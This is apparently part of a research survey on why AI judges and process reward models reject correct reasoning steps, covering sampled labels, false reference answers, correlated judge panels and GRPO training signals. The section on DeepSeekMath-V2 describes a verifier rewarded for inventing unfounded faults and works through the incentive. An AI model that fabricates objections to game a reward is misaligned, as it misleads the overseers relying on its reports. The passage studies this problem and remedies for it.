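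*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tests the route more directly, using linear equations whose steps have exact labels. Models that did well on standard solutions often failed on valid but unusual ones, especially when they had to locate the first invalid step. In some of these failures, the model may have placed a real error at the wrong step, so the result isn't a false-alarm rate. But the equations are simple enough that a missing convention or a hard calculation is unlikely to explain the failures.

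Some prompts are designed to prevent this problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, uses a prompt that tells the judge to match the steps of an alternative method to equivalent points in the marking scheme and forbids automatic deductions for omitting a step the scheme lists. *RefGrader* graded better when it used several reference solutions in a multi-step procedure, though the procedure also differed from simple grading in other ways.

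### Reasons found after the verdict

A judge may conclude that a solution is wrong before finding an error in any particular step, and then look for a step to blame. Some prompts encourage this. One baseline prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the judge to use the expected answer "to find any erroneous step". A mismatch between the final answer and the expected one is good evidence of an error, but it doesn't show which step is wrong.

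The best experiment on this is in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Yeadon and colleagues took 50 physics solutions that had correct final answers and no known errors. For each, they found a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, and told seven judges that this wrong answer was the correct one. They didn't change the solutions.

When the judges saw the false answer instead of the true one, the share of these solutions they flagged rose by an average of 58 percentage points. The false answer produced 199 new false alarms. In 165 of them (83%), the judge blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, although only the conclusion conflicted with the supplied answer. For five of the seven judges, that share was above 90%.

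Nothing in the blamed steps had changed, so the supplied answer must have caused the new flags. The judges were making the last of the five bad objections to step 3, even though the final answer here was correct. They returned only a verdict, a step number and a confidence score, so the experiment doesn't show what reasons they would have given for flagging those steps. The conflict might also have led a judge to search harder for an error and then misjudge a difficult step. In that case, the judge would have been suspicious before checking the step but would have reached its verdict only afterwards.

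The effect also worked in reverse when Yeadon and colleagues told the judges that wrong final answers were correct. In 177 of these cases, a judge given no reference answer had identified the exact faulty step. The judges passed 98 of those 177 (55%) when given the false confirmation, but only 2 when given the true answer.

Averaged over all eight judges, a true reference answer lowered the false-alarm rate per solution from 34% to 24% and raised the detection rate from 62% to 84%. But the judges also flagged a step after the first real error more often, in 35% of verdicts on faulty solutions, up from 21%. Yeadon and colleagues say this is consistent with judges working backwards from the conclusion, though their design can't confirm it.

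False reference answers also occur outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of very hard problems, and considered the reference answer incorrect or physically unsound for 16 of them.

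## How does a judge learn to mark correct steps as wrong?

A bad prompt or a false reference answer can make any judge reject a valid step. A trained judge may also have learned to do so, either because its training data labeled many correct steps as wrong or because it could invent faults and still earn reward.

Human step labels are expensive. For the PRM800K dataset, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) collected more than a million and kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions. Many other PRMs learn from labels that software derives from final answers.

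### Labelling by sampling

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) set out a widely used way to label steps. It needs only problems with known answers:

1. Cut a solution off after the step that needs a label.
2. Have a language model, called the completer, write several continuations from that point.
3. Compare the final answer of each continuation with the known answer.
4. Turn the result into a label. A hard label is "correct" if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and "wrong" if none does. A soft label is the share that reach it.

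*Math-Shepherd* used eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. Later papers call the method Monte Carlo estimation.

Suppose the problem is to find the last two digits of 7 raised to the power 7⁷. A solver's first step is to note that the last two digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 07, 49, 43, 01, so we only need the remainder when 7⁷ is divided by 4. This step is correct. The remainder is 3, so the answer is the third entry, 43.

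Suppose the completer is a small model that usually makes a mistake after this step, for example by reading 7⁷ as 7 × 7. If it reaches 43 only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail and the correct step is labeled "wrong". With a completer that succeeds half the time, that chance would be only 1 in 256.

A wrong step can also be labeled correct. Suppose the second step falsely claims that 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 because it is odd, which leads to the answer 07. If one continuation calculates that 7⁷ is 823,543, finds the correct remainder of 3, and ends with the right answer, 43, that single success is enough for a hard label of "correct". If each continuation has a 10% chance of repairing the error, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight will.

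Adding continuations therefore reduces the number of correct steps marked wrong but increases the number of wrong steps marked correct. *Math-Shepherd* reports that hard labels from four continuations matched hand labels on 86% of 160 steps from grade-school problems. Accuracy fell with more continuations, apparently because more wrong steps were marked correct.

A stricter rule could require several successes instead of one, but it would also label more correct steps as wrong on hard problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried a range of cut-offs with eight continuations. They recommend accepting a step after a single success because the resulting PRMs got worse as the cut-off rose.

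### A chance of success is not validity

*Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". That potential depends on the completer, but the first step in the example is valid whichever model continues from it. Zhang and colleagues point out that sampling gives the right labels for a value model, which predicts how likely a partial solution is to reach the correct answer. A PRM, however, is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct.

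More sampling solves only part of this problem. With eight continuations, a step with a true success rate of 50% will show two successes or fewer about 14% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* deals with this noise by training a PRM to predict both a success rate and how certain that rate is. But suppose a valid step on a hard problem has a true success rate of 30%. Even with no sampling error, a PRM that learned soft labels perfectly would give it 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the step.

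Human labels can also mix a step's correctness with the solution's prospects. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) told annotators to mark the first step that was either incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution. The second condition concerns the solution's prospects, although it depends on what is possible rather than on what a particular model achieves.

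The best evidence that sampled labels can cause false alarms comes from a comparison by Zhang and colleagues. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once by sampling and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, then trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on *Math-Shepherd*'s data. The table shows the three PRMs' results on ProcessBench. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate per solution, followed by the share of wrong solutions in which the PRM located the first error.

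| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 860,000 solutions | 8.8% / 62.3% | 28.1% / 35.2% | 58.7% / 12.7% | 45.6% / 12.1% |
| LLM judge, same solutions | 1.0% / 44.0% | 5.2% / 33.5% | 2.9% / 24.7% | 4.6% / 22.3% |
| Sampling, *Math-Shepherd* data | 4.1% / 46.4% | 3.4% / 18.9% | 6.2% / 7.4% | 5.0% / 4.0% |

On OlympiadBench, switching from sampled labels to the judge's labels cut false alarms from 58.7% to 2.9% and helped the PRM locate more errors. The solutions were the same, so the labels must account for the difference. The rise in false alarms from GSM8K to OlympiadBench is what we would expect if the PRM trained on sampled labels had learned to predict success, since success is less likely on harder problems.

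However, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data rejected few correct solutions at any level and missed most errors, so training on sampled labels doesn't always produce a judge that often rejects correct solutions. The two sampled datasets used different problems, solutions and completers, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

Developers may not notice the false alarms if they test a PRM only by having it choose among candidate answers. When Zhang and colleagues had PRMs pick the best of eight answers, the one trained on their sampled labels chose a correct answer 65.9% of the time on average, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. A score that predicts success suits this task well, and if the PRM scores every candidate too low by a similar amount, their ranking stays the same.

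### How many training labels are wrong?

Estimates of how often completers' labels match human labels vary widely. In *Athena* (2025), a weaker completer's labels matched PRM800K's human labels 78.2% of the time on a sample of 50 problems, and a stronger completer's matched 83.4% of the time. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, made the same kind of comparison with seven completers and found 61.0% to 66.5% agreement. None of these figures separates correct steps labelled "wrong" from wrong steps labelled "correct".

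*Math-Shepherd*'s 86% is probably a best case. Its steps came from grade-school problems that the completer had already trained on. When the team removed those problems from the completer's training data, the labels became clearly worse.

Some methods try to allow for the difficulty of a problem. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a PRM for software testing, labels most steps by whether they improve on the success rate of the steps before them, so a hard problem doesn't count against every step. The first step has no earlier step to improve on, so it is labeled correct only if at least half of its continuations succeed. When the team checked 450 labels by hand, it corrected 46 (10.2%).

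Human labels contain mistakes too. *VersaPRM* (2025) puts the accuracy of PRM800K at "around 80%", but cites only a GitHub discussion in a footnote. The paper gives no sample size or method for the estimate and doesn't say which kind of mistake is more common, so the figure is much weaker evidence than a published check of the labels would be.

It is also unclear whether the 80% refers to steps or whole solutions. Whole solutions are more plausible, and *VersaPRM* compares the 80% with a figure for whole solutions. PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution, so if 98% of its step labels were right and the mistakes were independent, about 80% of its solutions would have no wrong label. If a fifth of the step labels were wrong, it would be hard to explain why *Athena*'s labels matched them 94.1% of the time after the team kept only the labels on which its two completers agreed.

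*VersaPRM* itself uses labels from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model looked for the first error in each of 84,098 solutions to college-level questions in 14 subjects. Its prompt included the correct answer and definitions of a good and a bad step. The team then checked 30 solutions that the model had passed and 60 that it had flagged, and agreed with 83% of the passes but only 70% of the flags. If the 70% rate held for all 47,163 flagged solutions, about 14,000 of them would have a wrong label, though some of those would contain a real error in a different step.

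The team also tried the same labeller without the definitions and the correct answers. On the solutions it had originally passed, its agreement with people fell from 83% to 7%. If this was the same sample of 30, in which people had found 25 solutions correct, the labeller now rejected at least 23 of those 25. A PRM trained on such labels would learn from many false alarms. The test removed the definitions and the answers together, so we can't tell which did more to prevent false alarms.

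*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested how much label noise harms PRMs by randomly flipping labels in PRM800K. PRMs that only output a score were highly sensitive to the flips, while those that wrote out a check first were robust on mathematics. Random flips may understate the problem, because mistakes in sampled labels are more likely to cluster on hard problems, where a PRM can learn them as a pattern.

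### Two ways to clean up the labels

Zhang and colleagues clean their labels by having a language model also check each solution. They keep a solution only if the model and the sampling put the first error at the same step, or both find no error. They kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A correct step that scored 0 of 8 stays in the data as "wrong" only if the model also marks that step as wrong.

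Xie and colleagues' noise-aware method has two stages. In the first, a language model reads the continuations that reached the right answer and looks for any that did so by correcting the step being scored. Those no longer count as successes for that step. In the earlier example, the continuation that recalculated the remainder would no longer make the wrong step look correct.

The second stage deals with the remaining noise, especially correct steps labelled "wrong". Xie and colleagues train a PRM on the labels, then replace each label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set amount with that score. For example, a correct step labelled 0 that the PRM scores at 0.8 gets a new label of 0.8. They then retrain the PRM and repeat. This works only if a large disagreement usually means that the label is wrong. If the PRM has already learned to reject a certain kind of correct step,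 its scores will agree with the bad labels, and those labels won't be corrected.

The table compares PRMs trained on unfiltered sampled labels with PRMs trained using each remedy.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: false alarms | 9.8% → 3.6% | 34.2% → 9.6% | 72.0% → 14.5% | 58.1% → 17.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues: first errors located | 67.1% → 72.0% | 35.2% → 68.0% | 13.2% → 55.7% | 13.3% → 55.2% |
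| Xie and colleagues: false alarms | 7.3% → 4.9% | 22.2% → 20.2% | 39.9% → 39.5% | 45.4% → 38.1% |
| Xie and colleagues: first errors located | 33.2% → 65.5% | 21.5% → 55.2% | 12.6% → 35.8% | 12.9% → 32.9% |

The agreement filter raised accuracy on correct solutions by 6 to 58 percentage points. The noise-aware method raised it by 0.4 to 7.3 points and mainly helped to find errors. Both PRMs located more errors while raising fewer false alarms, and a change of threshold alone is unlikely to have done both.

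In the agreement filter, the second model looks at the step itself, so it can judge a step correct even when it scored 0 of 8. Xie and colleagues' model only removes successes, so it can't help a correct step that had none. That is left to the second stage, which cut false alarms by 6.2 points on Omni-MATH but raised them by 0.7 points on OlympiadBench, compared with the first stage alone.

The amount of data may also have contributed. Xie and colleagues used only 128,000 solutions, while a pool in Zhang and colleagues' work could contain 1.5 million even after filtering.

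Xie and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a subtraction in base 3. Their PRM trained on unfiltered labels gave 40.3 out of 100 to a step that converts 212 from base 3 to 23 in base 10, while the final PRM gave it 89.1. The result is correct, so they treat the low score as a mistake. But the step as printed writes the last term as 1 instead of 2, then adds it as 2. A strict judge could reasonably have marked the step down for that error.

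*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* found that filtering out solutions with conflicting labels changed the mix of solution lengths, which made PRMs that write out their checks perform worse when used across many subjects. Filtering also can't remove mistakes that both labellers make, which are perhaps most likely on the hardest steps.

*SCAN* (2025) is another attempt to train on noisy sampled labels. It reduces the noise using continuations from a single model. Xie and colleagues try to overcome the limitation of relying on a single model by having a second one read the continuations.

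### A reward that pays for invented faults

A critic that writes out its objections can learn a different bad habit. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a model trained to check proofs, called the verifier. Mathematical experts scored model-written proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound overall but had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if they were fatally flawed. The verifier had to list any faults it found, then give its own score.

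The first version of the reward had two parts:

reward = *format* × *score*, where *score* = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The *format* part is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. The formula does not depend on whether the listed faults exist. On a flawed proof, the verifier could therefore invent a fault, give the right score and get the full reward. A verifier that found the real error but judged it minor would get a lower reward.

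Shao and colleagues closed this gap with a second judge, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and checks whether each fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. To train it, they had experts rate the quality of the verifier's analyses. Its rating then became a third part of the verifier's reward:

reward = *format* × *score* × *meta*

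The *meta* part is 0 if every listed fault is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It is 1 if all the faults are real, the score fits them and the wording is accurate. The next table applies both formulas to a proof with a fatal error, assuming the second judge follows these rules correctly.

| What the verifier does | Its score | First reward | Reward with second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the real error | 0 | 1 | 1 |
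| Names only invented faults | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Names the real error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Names the real error but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds no fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training the verifier with a reward from the second judge raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second judge also measured this gain, so some of it may reflect analyses that suit that judge's preferences. Ratings from experts would be stronger evidence.

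### Does the habit carry over to correct proofs?

The gap Shao and colleagues describe concerns flawed proofs. On a correct proof, even the first reward penalised a false alarm, because a score of 0 received no reward and a score of 0.5 received half. But the verifier has to score each proof without a label showing whether it is correct.

Suppose the verifier finds no fault in a proof, but similar proofs have turned out to be fatally flawed 65% of the time, slightly flawed 10% of the time and correct 25% of the time. Under the first reward, inventing a fault and scoring the proof 0 earns 0.70 on average, while passing it earns 0.30. Training would favour rejection, and a quarter of these rejections would be false alarms with made-up reasons. So the habit of inventing faults could carry over, at least to proofs the verifier finds hard to judge.

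With a reliable second judge, the invented fault earns nothing. Passing the proof still earns 0.30, because the second judge is instructed to accept a report of no faults even if the proof is obviously wrong. The verifier now does better by passing the proof, which replaces a false alarm with what would be a missed error three times out of four.

Shao and colleagues do not report how often the verifier rejected correct proofs before and after they added the second judge, so whether any of this happened in practice is unknown. The accuracy of the verifier's scores did not change, which suggests that the effect was small, but a fall in false alarms could also have offset a rise in missed errors. Running both versions of the verifier on proofs that experts had given full marks would answer the question.

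The scoring rules could also teach the verifier to be strict. A correct proof that omits some details gets 0.5, and one that cites a published result without proving it can also get 0.5. A verifier that learns these rules well would raise false alarms under a more relaxed standard, such as QEDBench's expert rubric.

Shao and colleagues later used the two judges to label new proofs automatically. The verifier writes several analyses of each proof, and the second judge votes several times on every analysis that reports a fault. If the votes uphold enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. It gets 1 only if the votes uphold no reported fault. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out.

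In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. The rule favours rejection, because a few confirmed faults outweigh any number of analyses that found none. If both judges treat the same routine omission as fatal, a correct proof gets a low score, and the next verifier trains on that score. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figures.

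## How far can one flag be trusted in a long solution?

A judge that is usually right about single steps can still reject many correct solutions, because each step is another chance for a false alarm.

### How false alarms add up

Let *a* be the false-alarm rate per step. The judge passes a correct step with probability 1 − *a*. If its mistakes on different steps are independent, it passes all *n* steps of a correct solution with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

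1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

With *a* = 5%, the judge rejects 40% of correct ten-step solutions and 92% of correct fifty-step solutions. To reject only 10% of the correct fifty-step solutions, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per step.

The formula can also estimate the false-alarm rate per step from the share of correct solutions rejected, which is how the earlier estimates for GPT-4o on ProcessBench were made. Correct MATH solutions average six steps according to Zheng and colleagues, so GPT-4o's 23.4% rejection rate on them implies about 4.3% per step. The per-step estimate for Omni-MATH is 5.5%.

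Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, derive the same formula for a model that solves puzzles by extending a partial solution and deciding at each point whether to continue or turn back. A single false alarm can cut off the path to the solution, so the risk compounds with each decision along that path. A missed error wastes time on a dead end, but the search can still reach the solution. When Phua and colleagues made a trained judge too quick to turn back, the share of puzzles solved fell to almost zero. Missed errors are more serious when a judge checks finished solutions, because the judge may then accept a wrong one.

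### When false alarms cluster

The 40% figure assumes that false alarms on different steps are independent. Suppose instead that a judge has a 10% chance of flagging each step in half of all correct solutions, and never flags a step in the other half. Its average rate is still 5% per step, but it rejects only 33% of correct ten-step solutions.

However the false alarms are distributed, a judge that wrongly flags an average of 5% of steps will reject between 5% and 50% of correct ten-step solutions. It rejects 5% if it flags every step of a few solutions and none in the rest, and 50% if it never flags two steps in the same solution. The formula assumes independence, which gives a result near the top of this range, so it tends to overstate the share of correct solutions rejected.

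The backwards calculation has the opposite bias. If GPT-4o's false alarms cluster in certain solutions, its actual false-alarm rate per step on MATH is above 4.3%.

Student proofs give a rough check of whether false alarms are independent. *LeanSide* (2026) reports that its Lean-based system rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps (3.9%), excluding steps it had translated unfaithfully. The proofs averaged about 8.5 steps, so if false alarms were independent, the system would report an error in 29% of fully correct proofs. The actual share was the 20% mentioned earlier. Clustering of false alarms could explain the difference, but so could chance, given the small number of proofs.

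The evidence is stronger that false alarms cluster on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and judged one another's answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the judges marked 49.0% of correct answers as wrong in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. Judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and that answer was more often wrong on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found that the judge's own answer was wrong in 39.1% of the false alarms on the hard set.

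*VerifierBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the test of the same name in *AdvancedMathBench*, reports an extreme case among programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. Some of these programs rejected every test case for their task, right or wrong, and produced 88% to 96% of all false alarms. An average false-alarm rate across all the programs would describe neither group well.

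### How many flags are right?

Let *w* be the share of steps that are wrong and *d* the detection rate. The judge correctly flags a share *wd* of all steps and wrongly flags a share (1 − *w*)*a*, so the precision of a flag is

*wd* / (*wd* + (1 − *w*)*a*)

The experts in the *LeanSide* study counted 1,038 correct steps and 117 wrong ones. A judge that detected 80% of the wrong steps and falsely flagged 5% of the correct ones would raise about 94 true flags and 52 false ones, so 64% of its flags would be correct. If its false-alarm rate rose above about 9%, most of its flags would be wrong. At 10%, for example, it would raise about 104 false flags.

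If GPT-5 had the same detection and false-alarm rates on the student proofs as on Hard2Verify, only 61% of its flags would be right. On Hard2Verify, 91% are right because far more of the steps are wrong.

A judge's rejection of a whole solution also becomes less informative as the solution gets longer. The table below assumes that half of all solutions are correct and the other half contain exactly one wrong step. It also assumes that the judge flags 80% of wrong steps and 5% of correct steps, makes its mistakes independently, and rejects a solution if it flags any step.

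| Steps in the solution | Correct solutions rejected | Faulty solutions rejected | Rejected solutions that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 84% | 79% |
| 10 | 40% | 87% | 69% |
| 20 | 64% | 92% | 59% |
| 50 | 92% | 98% | 52% |

Half of the solutions were faulty to begin with, and a rejected fifty-step solution is barely more likely than that to be faulty, so the rejection is almost no evidence of an error. The judge rejects more of the faulty solutions as they get longer, but only because they contain more correct steps that it might wrongly flag. If false alarms were clustered in certain solutions, precision (the share of rejected solutions that are faulty) would fall more slowly with length.

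### Better policies make flags less reliable

If developers improve the policy, the model whose solutions the judge checks, but keep the same judge, there are fewer wrong steps to flag and more correct ones to flag by accident. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the precision of a flag drops from 64% when one step in ten is wrong to 25% when one step in fifty is wrong.

The remaining mistakes may also be harder to find. When Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to judge mathematics answers, it caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. Weaker models more often made obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to build a consistent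 argument on an early error.

Judges also rejected fewer correct answers from stronger models, which partly offsets these effects, but that change was smaller. Qwen2.5-72B's detection rate fell to a quarter of its earlier level, so its false-alarm rate would also have to fall to a quarter to keep the ratio between the two the same. Even then, a smaller share of its flags would be correct as wrong answers became rarer.

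If each flag leads to a correction, a judge that once helped can start to do harm. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models this with two more quantities: the chance *r* that a correction repairs a wrong step and the chance *b* that it damages a correct one. Checking helps only if

*wdr* > (1 − *w*)*ab*

With the same judge, if *r* is 70% and *b* is 50%, checking raises a policy's chance of completing ten steps without an error from 35% to 50% when the policy gets 90% of steps right. It lowers that chance from 82% to 71% when the policy gets 98% right.

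### Do several judges help?

A second opinion might seem an easy way to deal with an unreliable flag. How much it helps depends on how the verdicts are combined. With *k* independent judges that share the same error rates, the formulas are:

| The panel rejects when | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any judge objects | 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ | 1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ |
| Most of three judges object | 3*a*² − 2*a*³ | 3*d*² − 2*d*³ |
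| All judges object | *a*ᵏ | *d*ᵏ |

For a larger odd number of judges, the majority formula sums the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of them flag the step.

The first rule catches the most errors but also raises the most false alarms. It rejects at least as many correct solutions as the strictest judge does alone. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, a judge using a prompt tuned to find errors rejected 37.3% of correct proofs, so a panel that included this judge would reject at least that share under the first rule.

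The formulas also apply to repeated checks by one model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) had one model check each chain of thought three times, and compared accepting the chains that passed every check, most checks or at least one. According to the paper, accepting chains that pass at least one check makes false alarms exponentially rarer as the number of checks grows, provided that the checks are independent. Independence is a strong assumption when one model reads the same text three times.

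### Different models make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies are not independent either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges' errors were correlated, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If the average correlation is φ, the panel's number of effective votes is

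*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items but were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

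Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many items. But the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Newer models may be even more alike in their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well judges pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent ones. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

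Pairs of one frontier model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised its majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges alone reached 93.3%. Hossain and colleagues point out that effective votes measure how much independent information a panel provides and do not predict its majority accuracy.

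Neither study had models check reasoning steps, and the correlations do not separate false alarms from missed errors. A simple model can still show how a correlation of this size would affect the three voting rules. Suppose three judges each have a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 80%. Suppose also that they all share one verdict on 39% of items and decide independently on the rest, which produces a correlation of 0.39.

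| The panel rejects when | False alarms: independent → correlated | Detection: independent → correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Any judge objects | 27.1% → 20.4% | 99.2% → 91.7% |
| Most judges object | 2.8% → 5.6% | 89.6% → 85.9% |
| All judges object | 0.1% → 4.0% | 51.2% → 62.4% |

Correlation between judges makes every rule perform more like a single judge. A majority vote still beats a single judge on both measures here, but it raises twice as many false alarms as the formula predicts. Unanimous objection is affected most, with a false-alarm rate 40 times the predicted rate.

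### A panel that could not accept a proof

A failed check can also count as an objection. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that searched for a proof on an open problem in coding theory. The problem is to find what fraction of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Known bounds put the answer between 3/5 and 2/3.

They ran the system three times, for 186 hours in total. Whenever an agent claimed to have a complete proof, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed it, and all three had to approve. If a review failed for technical reasons, the system recorded it as a rejection.

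Twelve attempts reached the panel, which produced 36 reviews and approved none of the attempts. Ten of the reviews, all from Claude, contained no judgement. Eight of these had no readable output and two recorded a connection error. Each belonged to a different attempt, so the panel could not have accepted those ten attempts, whatever they contained. The system showed no warning, and the stored results looked the same as real rejections.

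These rejections may not have been false alarms, since the problem is still open and there is no sign that any of the attempts was correct. But a correct proof would also have failed in any of those ten cases.

The panel had one apparent benefit. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected, all of which gave the answer as exactly 2/3. With Gemini as the only judge, the system would have announced a solution three times. A majority rule would also have blocked these attempts, because no other judge approved them. But no expert examined the three proofs, and a second review by Gemini might have caught the same problems.

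The rejections also affected what the agents read later. The system kept a shared library of lemmas, small results that agents could reuse, and collected them from reviews as well as proof attempts. Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 came from critiques of rejected attempts. One of these was: "Balancing p with ½ − ⅛p gives p = 4/9, not 5/8." The arithmetic is right, but the reviewer wrote it to correct a mistake in a particular proof. Without that context, a later agent could take it for an established fact about the problem.

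Agents consulted the library 1,469 times, and 174 of the answers (11.8%) cited at least one lemma from a critique. Of these, 168 went to the run that used GPT-5.4 to write proofs. None of that run's own attempts had reached the panel, so every critique lemma it received came from a critique of another run's work.

Xu and colleagues stress that they measured how often agents saw these lemmas, not whether the lemmas did harm. Some were true but useless, and the 69 lemmas taken from proof attempts had not passed the panel either. Finding out whether the critiques misled the agents would require repeating the runs without the 24 lemmas and comparing the proofs.

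## What do false alarms do to a model trained on the verdicts?

When developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards, a false alarm makes the model in training (the policy) less likely to write that kind of correct solution. The harm depends on what else the policy wrote for the same problem and on whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. In most experiments, the reward is for the whole answer, so the rates below are per answer unless stated otherwise.

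### One wrong rejection in a group of eight

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to one problem, and a judge or a checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). Training then compares each answer with its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

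A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to write that answer again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose four of eight answers are correct and every verdict is right. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get −1.

If the judge rejects one of the correct answers, the average falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.48. The rejected answer's advantage drops from +1 to −0.77, the same as for the four wrong answers, while the three accepted answers rise to +1.29. The total advantage of the four correct answers falls from 4 to 3.1. It would also have fallen to 3.1 if the judge had accepted one wrong answer instead, so the two kinds of mistake reduce the total equally in an evenly split group.

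In other groups, their effects differ:

| Answers in the group | Judge's mistake | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 4 wrong | None | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 correct, 4 wrong | Rejects one correct answer | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 correct, 7 wrong | None | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 correct, 7 wrong | Rejects the correct answer | None accepted | 0 |
| 8 wrong | Accepts one wrong answer | +2.65 | −0.38 |
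| 8 correct | Rejects one correct answer | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When only one of eight answers to a hard problem is correct, it should get a very large advantage (+2.65). If the judge rejects it, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. If all eight answers are wrong and the judge accepts one, the damage is greater, because the wrong answer gets the +2.65.

On an easy problem, a false alarm can create a training signal where there should be none. If all eight answers are correct and the judge rejects one, training pushes the policy strongly away from that answer and slightly towards the other seven. The policy may stay just as accurate but write fewer answers like the rejected one.

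### How random errors weaken the signal

Let *a* be the false-alarm rate and *m* the missed-error rate, and suppose that the mistakes are otherwise random. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − *a*, and a wrong one earns *m*. The difference is

*J* = 1 − *a* − *m*

This is again the Youden index, *J*. If a share *s* of the policy's answers is correct, the average reward is *m* + *Js*. Subtracting that average leaves *J*(1 − *s*) for a correct answer and −*Js* for a wrong one. With a perfect judge, the values would be 1 − *s* and −*s*, so random errors multiply the signal by *J*.

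In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out that a policy trained with GRPO improves if *J* is above zero, drifts without improving if *J* is zero, and gets worse if *J* is below zero.

*J* weights false alarms and missed errors equally. On the difficult proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 has a *J* of about 0.52 and Claude Opus 4.8 about 0.34. GPT-5.5 would be the better source of rewards by this measure, although its false-alarm rate was almost six times that of Claude Opus 4.8.

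GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which strengthens the signal when nearly all of them are the same. The two kinds of mistake can therefore have different effects even when *J* is equal.

### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems, with eight answers per problem. They used tests to check whether each program was correct, then flipped some verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 training steps. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training, and the table shows its results afterwards.

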